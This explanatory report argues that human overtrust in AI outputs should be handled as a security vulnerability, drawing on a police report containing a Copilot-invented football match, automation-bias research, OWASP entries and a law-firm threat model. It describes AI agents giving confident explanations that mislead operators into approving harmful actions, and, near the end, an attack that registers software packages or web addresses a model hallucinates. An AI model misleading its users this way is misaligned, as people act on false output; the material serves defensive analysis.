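# Treating Human Overtrust in AI Outputs as a Security Vulnerability

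## Overtrust, automation bias and the basic terms of security

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) means trusting an AI system's output more than its reliability warrants. It matters because people act on what they trust. They paste an answer into a report, install the software package that a chatbot named or follow its advice about a medicine, and some of those answers are false. Psychologists were studying the same habit in the 1990s, in people who worked with automated cockpits. A security team would treat overtrust as a weakness in a larger system, rather than as a usability problem to solve with clearer displays and better explanations. It would ask who or what could cause harm through that weakness, count how many wrong outputs get through, and add safeguards that still work when nobody is paying attention.

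### An invented football match

In October 2025 West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, wrote a report on the risks of an upcoming match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report was for the city's safety advisory group, a council body that advises on safety at sports grounds. According to the report, Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place. Someone in the force told the chief inspector of constabulary that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and was "an AI hallucination" (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). The chief constable had told both the inspectors and a committee of MPs that the force used no AI, but he later admitted in a letter to the MPs that it had used AI (*West Midlands police admit AI error*,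 from the trade news site Computing).

Copilot produced a false sentence, nobody looked the match up, and the force sent the sentence to a body whose advice could keep supporters out of a stadium. The invented match would have done no damage if any one of these had not happened.

It is less clear how much damage the invented match did. It did not cause the ban, because the group had first decided to exclude Maccabi's supporters on 16 October, eight days before it received the report. But the group's chair had promised to rely on the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban stood. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) goes further than Cooke. The MPs concluded from confidential evidence that some key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that senior officers repeated them to the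 safety group and to Parliament. They judged that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence". In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is acting on an AI output. Copying the match into the report was reliance, but we can't tell from the report how much the person who ran the search trusted Copilot. Overreliance, the behaviour that overtrust produces, is acting on an output that is wrong. A careful person who checks the output but misses the error and acts on it has still overrelied, because the definition depends on the output and not on the person's diligence. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring an output that is right, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused to work with automated controllers.

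Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use "overreliance" a little more widely, to include giving a system a task it should not have. Cases that fit the narrower sense are easier to count. They also point out that trust and reliance do not rise and fall together, because people rely on a tool for other reasons, such as saving time. Someone with a deadline may paste in a line they half doubt.

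A hallucination is AI output that states something false or non-existent as if it were fact. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) describes hallucinations as fluent statements that neither the model's input nor the facts support. The term refers only to the output, so an error that a reader catches is still a hallucination, even though the reader did not over-rely on it.

### Following bad advice and missing what the aid missed

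Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or to miss what it fails to flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, in this case something like "if the computer has given an answer, I don't need to look for myself".

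Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation from the aid, as with the West Ham sentence. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the aid raised no alarm. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for a day, until it ran aground. A chatbot's summary of a contract can lead a reader to the same kind of error if it leaves out the one dangerous clause.

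Omissions are the harder errors to defend against because they leave the reader nothing to check. Liu and Gao found a similar pattern when they had language models audit computer code using notes from another tool, some of them fabricated. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because they led the models to check the code.

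The terms misuse and disuse come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, which organized existing research and reported no new experiment. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglect of it. They attributed much disuse to false alarms, which they blamed on designers who forget how rare the target event is. For example, if a hypothetical detector catches 99% of faults and wrongly sounds on 1% of normal readings, and one reading in 10,000 is a fault, operators will hear about a hundred false alarms for every true one. They will presumably learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people who still work in it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, which moves some of the blame from users to designers and managers.

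The usual starting point for numbers on both kinds of error is a flight simulation study that Skitka and colleagues published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on that work, describes 80 students who each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or when a gauge drifted into its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

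On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but missing 2.44 of six means 59%.) The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the aided students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they had accurate instruments in front of them. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

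Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The whole gain came from the 88 events on which the aid was right, where aided students scored 83.03 and unaided students 71.85. These scores imply that on the twelve events where the aid failed, aided students gave about 5.6 correct responses and unaided students about 11.8. A usability team would reasonably keep the aid because it raised the average, but a security team would worry about the twelve failures, since an attacker can choose when the aid is wrong.

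The students in Skitka's study underrated the aid and still followed it into error. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%. This is hard to explain by overtrust, because it suggests that people can rely too much on an aid without overrating it, at least when their opinion is measured by asking for a percentage. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and nothing real depended on the gauges, so the error rates themselves should not be applied to a cockpit or a police station.

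*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a systematic review, started from 13,821 papers and kept 74, mostly from aviation and healthcare. The studies measured such different things that only four, all from healthcare, were pooled. Each compared people who had wrong computer advice with people who had no computer advice. People made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the wrong advice and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The pooled relative increase was 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Many people who appeared to follow the wrong advice would therefore have made the wrong decision without it, and a study with no comparison group would have attributed all of those errors to the advice.

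A cleaner measure compares each person's answer before and after the advice. In four other studies that Goddard found, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of these studies, people switched from wrong to right in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%, so the advice improved their accuracy overall. The four studies reported these switches incidentally and without control groups. Studies also disagree on whether commission or omission errors are more common. Skitka's students followed bad instructions (commission) more often than they missed events the system didn't flag (omission), but Goddard cites a 1997 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues that found omission errors at 55% and commission errors at zero.

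### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation for overtrust is that it saves effort. Checking takes effort every time but helps only when the output is wrong. A student who verified every instruction from Skitka's aid would have found an error in about one of every sixteen. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, links the failure to notice AI fabrications to this pull towards the "cognitive path of least resistance".

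Some of Skitka's later experiments fit the effort account well. Seventy students imagined an aircraft in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. They knew how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down, 18 times. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), they averaged 0.01. Because the students showed almost no overall bias when the contrary evidence was already in front of them, Skitka inferred that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges rather than looked and discounted them. But failing to look cannot explain every error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 study, describes findings of "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people opened the information that showed the automation to be wrong and still made the error.

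A second account holds that people grant machines special authority, but the evidence conflicts. Goddard cites one experiment in which participants were inclined to favour an automated aid over a human one. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants weighed numeric predictions about teachers. They were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, and in the third experiment, with civil servants, they were less likely to. People may still grant a machine about as much authority as an expert, which is a lot for a tool that can make up events such as football matches.

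Divided attention explains why people miss problems better than it explains why they follow bad advice. Skitka's students had to track a target with a joystick while monitoring gauges, and the aid gave them a reason to stop scanning the gauges. Goddard's review found studies in which heavier workloads increased reliance on automation, though in one of them harder trials made people look more closely. Skitka's aided students tracked the target no better than the others, so the attention saved on the gauges did not obviously help them with the joystick task. In a follow-up with 144 students, pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, and an on-screen prompt to verify made no difference.

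A system's good record also encourages overtrust, because users learn from each correct output that checking wastes time. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* treats it as known that highly accurate automation increases the rate of automation bias. Experimenters exploit this effect, as in one radiology trial where they made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility before introducing wrong ones.

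A little arithmetic shows why the effect of a good record matters more to a security team than to a usability team. Call the share of wrong outputs that people detect before acting the catch rate, and the share that they act on the acceptance rate, which is one minus the catch rate. The proportion of all outputs that are both wrong and acted on is then

error rate × (1 − catch rate).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model errs 10% of the time and its users catch half of the errors, so five outputs in a hundred do harm. A better model errs 2% of the time, but its users relax and catch only a tenth of the errors, so 1.8 outputs in a hundred do harm. The usual measure, the rate of harmful outputs, has improved a great deal. But if an attacker can plant a false output, the model's own error rate does not affect the attack. Its success depends on whether users catch that output, and the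 catch rate has dropped from 50% to 10%.

Fluent text probably strengthens the authority account most. Ibrahim and colleagues list the features of language models that imitate expertise, including citations, structured answers and a confident tone, and observe that hallucinations have the same tone as facts. The imaginary West Ham match, for example, had two clubs, a named competition, a stage and a date. Fluency should also make checking take more effort, because it removes obvious clues, such as a garbled phrase or a missing figure, that show a reader where to look. And if right and wrong answers read alike, the trust earned by right answers will carry over to wrong ones. The connection between fluency and divided attention is less clear. All of this is inference, however. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the idea that fluent language worsens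 automation bias plausible, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

### The security terms, applied to Birmingham

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker or an accident can turn into harm. Whether overtrust belongs on official lists of vulnerabilities is disputed, but West Midlands Police had a vulnerability in the ordinary sense of the word, because text from a search tool could enter an official report without anyone having to confirm it. The weakness was not in Copilot alone, since any such tool will sometimes be wrong, or in one person's credulity.

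A threat is anything that might exploit the weakness, whether an accident or a person with a motive. In Birmingham it was an accident, an ordinary hallucination. Someone who wanted the supporters banned could have exploited the same weakness if they knew how to get the tool to read a false story.

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who or what could harm it, and by which route. A short one for the force would name the safety group's decision as the thing to protect, and hallucination, haste and deliberate planting as the sources of harm. The route runs from the search box to a draft, then to the finished report, and then to the council's meeting.

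That route crosses at least two trust boundaries, points where information or a request passes to a person or program with more power to act. Copilot's sentence crossed the first when someone put it in a police document, where it took on the standing of police intelligence. It crossed the second when the force gave the document to the safety group, whose members could not tell which line came from a chatbot. Cooke found that the force pressed its case so hard that the group had "little or no option" but to accept it.

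A control is any measure that makes a harmful event less likely, less damaging or easier to detect. The force had a suitable control in its dedicated intelligence structure, which such material was supposed to go through. Some of the report's contents bypassed it, and the commander responsible for intelligence on the match took no part in preparing the report. The chair of the safety group had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but asking for this did not provide a way to detect errors.

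Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied. If the report had gone through the intelligence structure, someone would probably have checked the West Ham match and removed it. Reviewers would have been less likely to catch the other errors. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only the match to AI. He blames the force's exaggerated picture of the Maccabi supporters on confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. Reviewers who shared the force's belief might well have accepted an exaggeration with some truth in it, whether a chatbot or a colleague had written it.

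## Deciding whether overtrust counts as a vulnerability, and whose it is

To decide whether something counts as a vulnerability, security teams often start from the top-ten lists of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. These lists have become a common baseline for security programmes, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. The list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) has included overtrust since its first edition in 2023, but OWASP has changed its view of where the weakness lies.

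### From Overreliance to Misinformation

The ninth entry in OWASP's 2023 list of LLM risks, *LLM09*, was titled "Overreliance". It says overreliance occurs when a model gives wrong information in an authoritative manner and "people or systems trust this information without oversight or confirmation". OWASP's first example was a system "designed without proper checks and balances", which puts much of the fault on whoever built it. Only two of the four attack scenarios involve an attacker. In one, an attacker feeds misleading material to a news organization that writes its articles with an LLM. In the other, a developer installs a malicious package because the model recommended a code library that did not exist. The remaining two scenarios are accidental plagiarism and insecure code.

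The 2025 edition renamed the entry "Misinformation" and made false output its main subject. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* calls overreliance only "a related issue", in which users "place excessive trust in LLM-generated content, failing to verify its accuracy". The description no longer mentions the designer who left out the checks. OWASP's first recommendation in 2023 was to monitor and review outputs. In 2025 it was retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents before it answers, and human oversight came third. A team that followed the older entry would look for places where nobody checks the output, while a team that followed the newer one might only look for a more accurate model.

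OWASP (2026) released the third edition of its LLM Top 10 at the start of August, and Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. The definition now covers information credible enough "to influence a human decision, automated workflow or an agent action", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SecureFlag's *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's page on the entry, places the core risk in trusting and acting on the output rather than in the model's error. This is close to OWASP's original position, except that a program may now be relying on the output instead of a person. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, gives an example in which a coding assistant invents a flaw and files a critical ticket about it, and an engineer spends three hours looking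 for it.

OWASP also keeps a separate list for agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending email or changing files. The list dates from December 2025, and its ninth entry is ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe it this way: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". They attach a named incident to six of the ten entries, but not to this one. Microsoft adds a second harm, the extraction of sensitive information from a trusting user. Microsoft's controls for ASI09 prevent data leaks and detect risky interactions, so they fit this second harm much better than the first. If an agent talks an employee into approving a fraudulent payment, the log will show only that an authorized employee approved a payment.

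NIST, the US standards agency that writes much of the country's security guidance, classified the problem differently. Its 2024 risk profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, has a category called "Human-AI Configuration", which covers arrangements between people and AI systems that can lead to automation bias, overreliance or emotional entanglement. Information security and confabulation (NIST's word for hallucination) are separate categories. Human-AI Configuration also includes algorithmic aversion, the habit of rejecting advice because it comes from a machine. This causes underreliance, so NIST treats too little trust as a failure too. OWASP's entries don't cover underreliance, and a security team that works only from them could make staff ignore a tool that is usually right and consider overtrust fixed.

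### What the incident count can and cannot show

Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project leaders also collected records of 7,714 incidents and built classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. The classifiers found that 6,639 of the records had enough detail to sort. The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to the software security company ReversingLabs. In the final ranking, the practitioners' vote counts for three quarters and the incident data for one quarter. The leaders kept the vote dominant because they did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

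Practitioners put Misinformation near the bottom of their vote, and the incident record put it near the top. Invicti describes this as the widest gap on the list. Some invented ranks show how the weighting mutes such a gap. An entry that came ninth in the vote and second in the data would average ¾ × 9 + ¼ × 2 = 7.25, about where Misinformation ended up. (OWASP can't have averaged ranks in quite this way. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, came first in the vote and outside the top ten in the data. On a plain average it would have lost first place to sensitive information disclosure, which came second in both.)

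OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that teams fight it hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. Invicti's explanation for Misinformation is that teams still picture a chatbot misleading one reader, when model output now drives tools and code. Both explanations are plausible, but if a low count means that defences work and a high count means that people are complacent, almost any mismatch between the vote and the data can be explained in the vote's favour or against it.

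The choice of databases may also explain some of the gap. A vulnerability database records flaws in products, so it would rarely include an invented court case or a chatbot's bad advice, while a database of AI harms collects such stories. Misinformation may have scored high partly because OWASP used a source full of it. The practitioners were asked about security risks and may have ignored the same stories because they didn't consider them security problems. A raw count also leaves out how many outputs people used without trouble, so it cannot give a rate. I would not put much weight on the difference between seventh place and ninth or third. The count does show that wrong outputs with real consequences are common in the record, which makes it hard to dismiss the problem as hypothetical.

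### Why a 2% lapse rate fails as a defence

Suppose an attacker gets the same false answer in front of all 200 employees of a firm, and each has a 2% chance of acting on it. As an average this looks excellent, because 98 encounters in every 100 end well. A usability team would have little reason to spend more money on the problem. The attacker, though, may need only one employee to install the package or change the bank details on an invoice. The chance that all 200 decline is 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times, so the chance that at least one acts is

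1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98.

The attack works about 98% of the time. If training halves each person's lapse rate from 2% to 1%, the attack still works 87% of the time. To cut its success rate to 5%, the firm would need a lapse rate of about 0.026%, or one in 3,900 encounters. In Skitka's flight simulator study, students followed wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time.

The formula assumes that one employee's decision makes no difference to the odds for any other. But colleagues share a tool, a training course and a chat channel, and some false answers are more convincing than others. Suppose that nobody believes nine out of ten false answers, and each employee has a 20% chance of believing the tenth. The average is still 2%, but a single attack now succeeds only about 10% of the time, which is much better for the firm. Trying ten different answers raises the chance of at least one success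 to 65%, and an attacker who can test drafts beforehand will start with the convincing one.

Employees can also protect each other by reporting false answers. Suppose the lapse rate is still 2%, and each employee has a 5% chance of reporting the false answer instead. If employees see the answer one after another and the firm withdraws it at the first report, the attacker wins only when someone lapses before anyone reports it, which happens two times in seven, or 29%. With these invented figures, a modest reporting rate protects the firm far better than halving the lapse rate. But 29% is a best case, because real firms respond more slowly and 200 people may see the same answer within a minute.

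### Objections to the label

The oldest objection is that security people blame users for problems that security people created. *Users Are Not the Enemy*, a 1999 study of passwords by Anne Adams and Angela Sasse, made this case from 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews. It found that staff whom security departments regarded as careless wrote passwords down largely because their employers gave them too many to remember and made them change them too often. Treating overtrust as a vulnerability could repeat the mistake. A firm can give its staff a fast tool, a tight deadline and nothing to check the answers against, then record their trust as a defect. The 2025 OWASP wording, which describes users "failing to verify", already tends to blame users. Blame also discourages reporting, since people who expect punishment for a lapse will hide it, and the reports were what brought the attacker's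 chance down to 29%.

This is a good argument against writing "staff trust AI too much" in a risk register, but a weaker one against counting lapses, since Adams and Sasse studied users' behavior to find out what was wrong with the system.

Others object that a vulnerability needs someone to exploit it, and no attacker caused Copilot to invent a football match. If every product defect that can hurt someone is a vulnerability, the word no longer helps a security team decide what to work on, and the team ends up responsible for accuracy, plagiarism and customer service. OWASP's 2025 entry is open to this criticism because it includes an "attack scenario" in which a company's medical chatbot gives poor information and patients come to harm. OWASP notes that the breakdown "did not require a malicious attacker". The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, which says outright that overreliance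 is a vulnerability, gives three examples under the heading "How attacks work". Only the first, in which a chatbot tells a user that a scam email looks safe, centres on an attacker.

However, security practice has never been as strict as the objection implies. NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment lists accidents and human error as threat sources, and its definition of a vulnerability includes weak procedures and internal controls. A hospital that lost its records in a flood because it kept no backup had a vulnerability. A security team can reasonably take on both accidents and attacks as long as it keeps separate figures for them, since an attacker doesn't depend on the model's own error rate.

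The hardest objection to treating overtrust as a vulnerability is that it can't be patched. A software flaw belongs to a particular version of a program, so the maker can write a fix, send it to every copy, and test that it worked. Trust varies from person to person, and in the same person over the course of a week. The effects of training fade, new staff arrive, and a run of good answers makes people less cautious. No test can show that overtrust has been fixed, so a ticket for it could never be closed.

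All of this is true, but it is also true of prompt injection, which tops OWASP's list and is still treated as a vulnerability. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that in prompt injection "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero", since a model takes in instructions and data through the same channel. OWASP advises building the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model, rather than trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and the same approach works for employees who are fooled.

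### Testing the claim that the weakness is a combination

Many people answer the objections by saying that the weakness is a combination of a false output, an interface that makes it look reliable and a workflow that lets it through. NIST's word "configuration" also suggests this view. It takes the blame off the individual and gives defenders something they can change. It also fits the Birmingham case, where changing any one of the three could have kept the invented match out of the report.

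Blaming "the combination" is also suspiciously easy, because every accident has several necessary conditions and the phrase can become a polite way of holding nobody responsible. A security team needs a finding that it can reproduce, assign to someone and test again after a repair. "Text from an AI search tool can reach the safety advisory group without anyone confirming it against a source" is a much better finding than "Officers trust Copilot too much", which meets none of these requirements. A tester could put a made-up fixture into a draft and see whether it reached the group. The force could then change the procedure, and the tester could repeat the exercise.

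A good entry in a vulnerability register would therefore describe where decisions rely on unchecked AI outputs, rather than overtrust alone. Overtrust is the reason to expect false outputs to affect those decisions.

The distinction is harder to maintain when the check on the path is a person. The Isle of Man centre recommends human review for high-impact outputs such as customer advice and system changes. If the reviewer trusts the tool as much as the author did, the review adds little beyond a signature, and overtrust is a fault in the control itself. The register could sensibly record this as a review step whose catch rate nobody has measured.

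### Who should own it

Expert opinion does not settle who is responsible for overtrust. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Overreliance ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but 20th by expected severity, while false information was among the five most severe risks. This is odd because false information does much of its harm through people who rely on it. Across the risks overall, the experts considered users among the most vulnerable and gave them at most moderate responsibility. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

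For overreliance, the experts rated developers and deployers (the organizations that put AI into their own work or products) almost equally responsible, at 4.2 and 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. One expert made a stronger case against deployers, observing that firms that buy models "can and will ignore even effective mitigations" and often have incentives to do so.

Large companies seldom mention overreliance on AI in public. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of the same 24 risks. Of the 100 largest companies, six acknowledged overreliance, while 41 acknowledged discrimination and 16 acknowledged false information. An estimated 1.5% of the largest thousand acknowledged overreliance (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 5.5%). Three of the six were among the 13 developers of general-purpose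 AI in the top 100. None of the 21 finance and insurance companies in the top 100 mentioned overreliance, although the experts had rated their sector extremely vulnerable to it.

Even these figures may overstate how much attention companies pay to overtrust, because the category also includes emotional dependence on chatbots, though a company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly traded when the team drew it up in December 2025. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk a measure was for. A customer or regulator who reads that a bank has "human oversight" therefore can't tell whether anyone there has considered that the human might simply accept the AI's output.

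Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, give a more practical indication of what developers will accept. When OpenAI opened its programme in April 2023, it excluded reports about the content of model responses, including hallucinations, unless the reporter could show a further security effect on one of its services. Google's reward programme for AI flaws, which opened in October 2025, also excludes content problems and directs people to the feedback tools inside its products. These exclusions are defensible because wrong answers are easy to produce, may not recur the next day, and can't be fixed one at a time. But a researcher who finds that a model keeps recommending the same non-existent package has found something an attacker can use, and rules like these give the developer a reason to reject the report.

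The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

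Awareness offers little protection, since Skitka's students underrated their aid and still made errors by following it. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, it requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The EU has deferred the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, as Saeri and colleagues note in their study of disclosures. Even once they apply, a general assistant that an official uses to look something up for a report would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

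Courts and tribunals have not waited for the Act to decide who is responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada, the deployer, to compensate a traveller who had trusted wrong information about fares from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

The deploying organization seems the right default owner of overtrust. The developer can lower the error rate, show sources and display uncertainty, and should be responsible for doing so, but it can't see when a search result is about to enter a police report. The employee reading the result can see that, but usually has no power over the deadline or the procedure. Only the deployer can see and change the whole path from output to decision. Within the organization, the owner should be whoever is responsible for the decision that the output feeds, because a security team can test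 the path but can't decide how officers write reports. In Birmingham, the owner would have been the senior officer behind the report to the safety group.

This leaves out people who use a chatbot for themselves, with no employer and no procedure for checking an answer before they act on it. For them, only the developer is left to change anything.

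## Drawing the threat model

Whoever is responsible for a decision needs to know every way an AI output can reach it and who checks the output along the way. Security teams find this out by threat modelling. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by 15 practitioners, reduces the method to four questions: what is the team building, how could it fail, how should the team respond, and was the analysis good enough?

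For overtrust, a team can answer the first two questions in five steps. The team draws how information travels from the model to a person and on to an action, then marks the trust boundaries. It lists what needs protecting and where false output could come from. Finally, it records the check that already exists at each boundary.

A law firm is a good example because its product is text that other people act on. Suppose a firm of 60 lawyers gives its staff an AI research assistant that searches a commercial case database, the firm's own files and the web. An associate (a junior lawyer) asks it a question and gets a memo with citations. She uses the memo to write a brief, a client's written legal argument to a court. A partner reviews the brief using the assistant's own summary of the cited cases. Local counsel, a lawyer who practises in that court's area, then signs and files it.

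### The diagram

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar et al., 2025) shows how to draw such a system by applying to human overseers the data-flow diagram that security teams use for software. Five of the paper's seven authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. In the diagram, a rectangle stands for someone outside the system, such as a user. A circle is a single process, and a double circle is a group of processes that a more detailed diagram can break down. Labelled arrows show what data moves where, and dashed lines mark the trust boundaries.

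Ditz and colleagues draw the overseer as a circle, the symbol for a process, to reflect the person's active role. A process has inputs and outputs and can fail, so the team has to write down what the partner receives and what she does with it. If she were a rectangle, the team could treat her as a fixed point outside the system and write "partner approves".

The first version of the diagram will probably omit some of the ways people use the system. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to map the system as it really operates, including where it requires human approval and what enforces that. In the example firm, associates also paste the assistant's answers into emails to clients, which no partner sees. The firm's AI policy doesn't mention this route, but a team would find it by asking associates what they did with their last ten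 answers. West Midlands Police had a similar gap between its official route and its real one.

### The boundaries

Ditz and colleagues extend trust boundaries from computer permissions to the right to intervene, so that whoever is on the higher side of a boundary can stop or correct whoever is on the lower side. The law firm case needs this extension because the partner may have exactly the same computer permissions as the associate, but she can stop the brief. Overtrust causes harm when text crosses the boundary and nobody uses that right, because the text gains the authority of the person who could have stopped it.

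The firm has five boundaries to mark. The first four are where outside documents enter the assistant, where the assistant's memo enters the associate's draft, where the draft goes to the partner, and where the approved brief goes through local counsel to the court. The fifth is on the email route, where the assistant's answer reaches a client with only the associate in between.

The second boundary belongs in the threat model even when the tool comes from a respected legal publisher. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Westlaw is one of the databases that lawyers use to check citations.

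### What needs protecting

Security teams traditionally protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the firm, these mean that outsiders can't read client files, that data and software stay correct, and that the research tool works when a lawyer needs it. The firm could meet all three goals and still file a brief that cites an invented case.

Ditz and colleagues therefore add four human conditions to the list of things to protect, arguing that overseers can meet their obligations only if their oversight is effective. The conditions come from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the German paper. Sterz and colleagues reason that a person can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power) and the person can carry out that action (self-control), knows about both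 the risk and the action (epistemic access), and wants to prevent the harm (fitting intentions).

Applied to the partner, the conditions become questions that the firm can answer:

- **Access to knowledge.** Does she have the cited cases in front of her, or only the draft and the assistant's summary? Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge, only enough for the task.
- **Power to intervene.** Can she delay the filing? If the brief reaches her ten minutes before a midnight deadline, her right to object is close to what they call a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that doesn't work.
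- **Self-control.** Can she keep her attention on the task? They count boredom as a threat here, and the fortieth citation in a brief is boring.
- **Fitting intentions.** Does she want the brief to be right more than she wants it finished? Ditz and colleagues note that poor working conditions can erode motivation without any malice.

A recent Delaware case shows how a signature can stand in for all four. The local counsel told a federal court that he had received, at the last minute, a brief containing AI-invented authorities, but he took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional conduct rules, but sanctioned only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The local counsel could presumably have refused to file the brief, but he had little time to discover the invented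 authorities.

The four conditions are better for finding reviews that can't work than for certifying ones that do. They are much harder to monitor than the traditional three, because software can report that a server is down but there is no equivalent alert when a partner stops concentrating. They also rest on a philosophical argument rather than an experiment, and Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on human oversight as mixed.

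Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* suggests two more assets, correct responses and user trust. Correctness clearly belongs on the firm's list. Because the problem is too much trust, the firm would do better to replace user trust with its lawyers' ability to tell when the assistant is wrong.

### Three sources of false output

The first source is ordinary model error, which needs no attacker. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the false citations in real court filings into five kinds:

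- The case does not exist.
- The case name and the reference belong to two different cases.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quoted words do not appear in the case.
- The case is real but does not support the claim.

Looking up the reference exposes the first two, but the other three require someone to open the case and read it.

An AI answer can cite a real source on the right topic and still mislead. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes an answer that cites a federal rule for a 30-day limit on appeals. The rule does contain that limit, but the answer is too broad because the limit is 60 days when the federal government is a party. A firm that missed the exception might wrongly tell a client that the other side had appealed too late.

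The second source is an outsider who exploits a model's predictable errors and doesn't need access to the model or anything it reads. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, divides the method into two entries. AML.T0062, *Discover LLM Hallucinations*, covers finding names that a model invents. AML.T0060, *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, covers creating something real under such a name, for example a software package, website or email address. Different models have produced the same false names, so an outsider who finds one using one model may be able to use it against people who rely on another.

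The assistant might invent the web address of a court's payment page, and an outsider could then register that address, which nobody can do with an invented court case. A lawyer's most natural check is whether a reference exists. That check would catch an invented case, but it would reassure her about the website because the outsider has made it exist, so she would have to check who owns the site.

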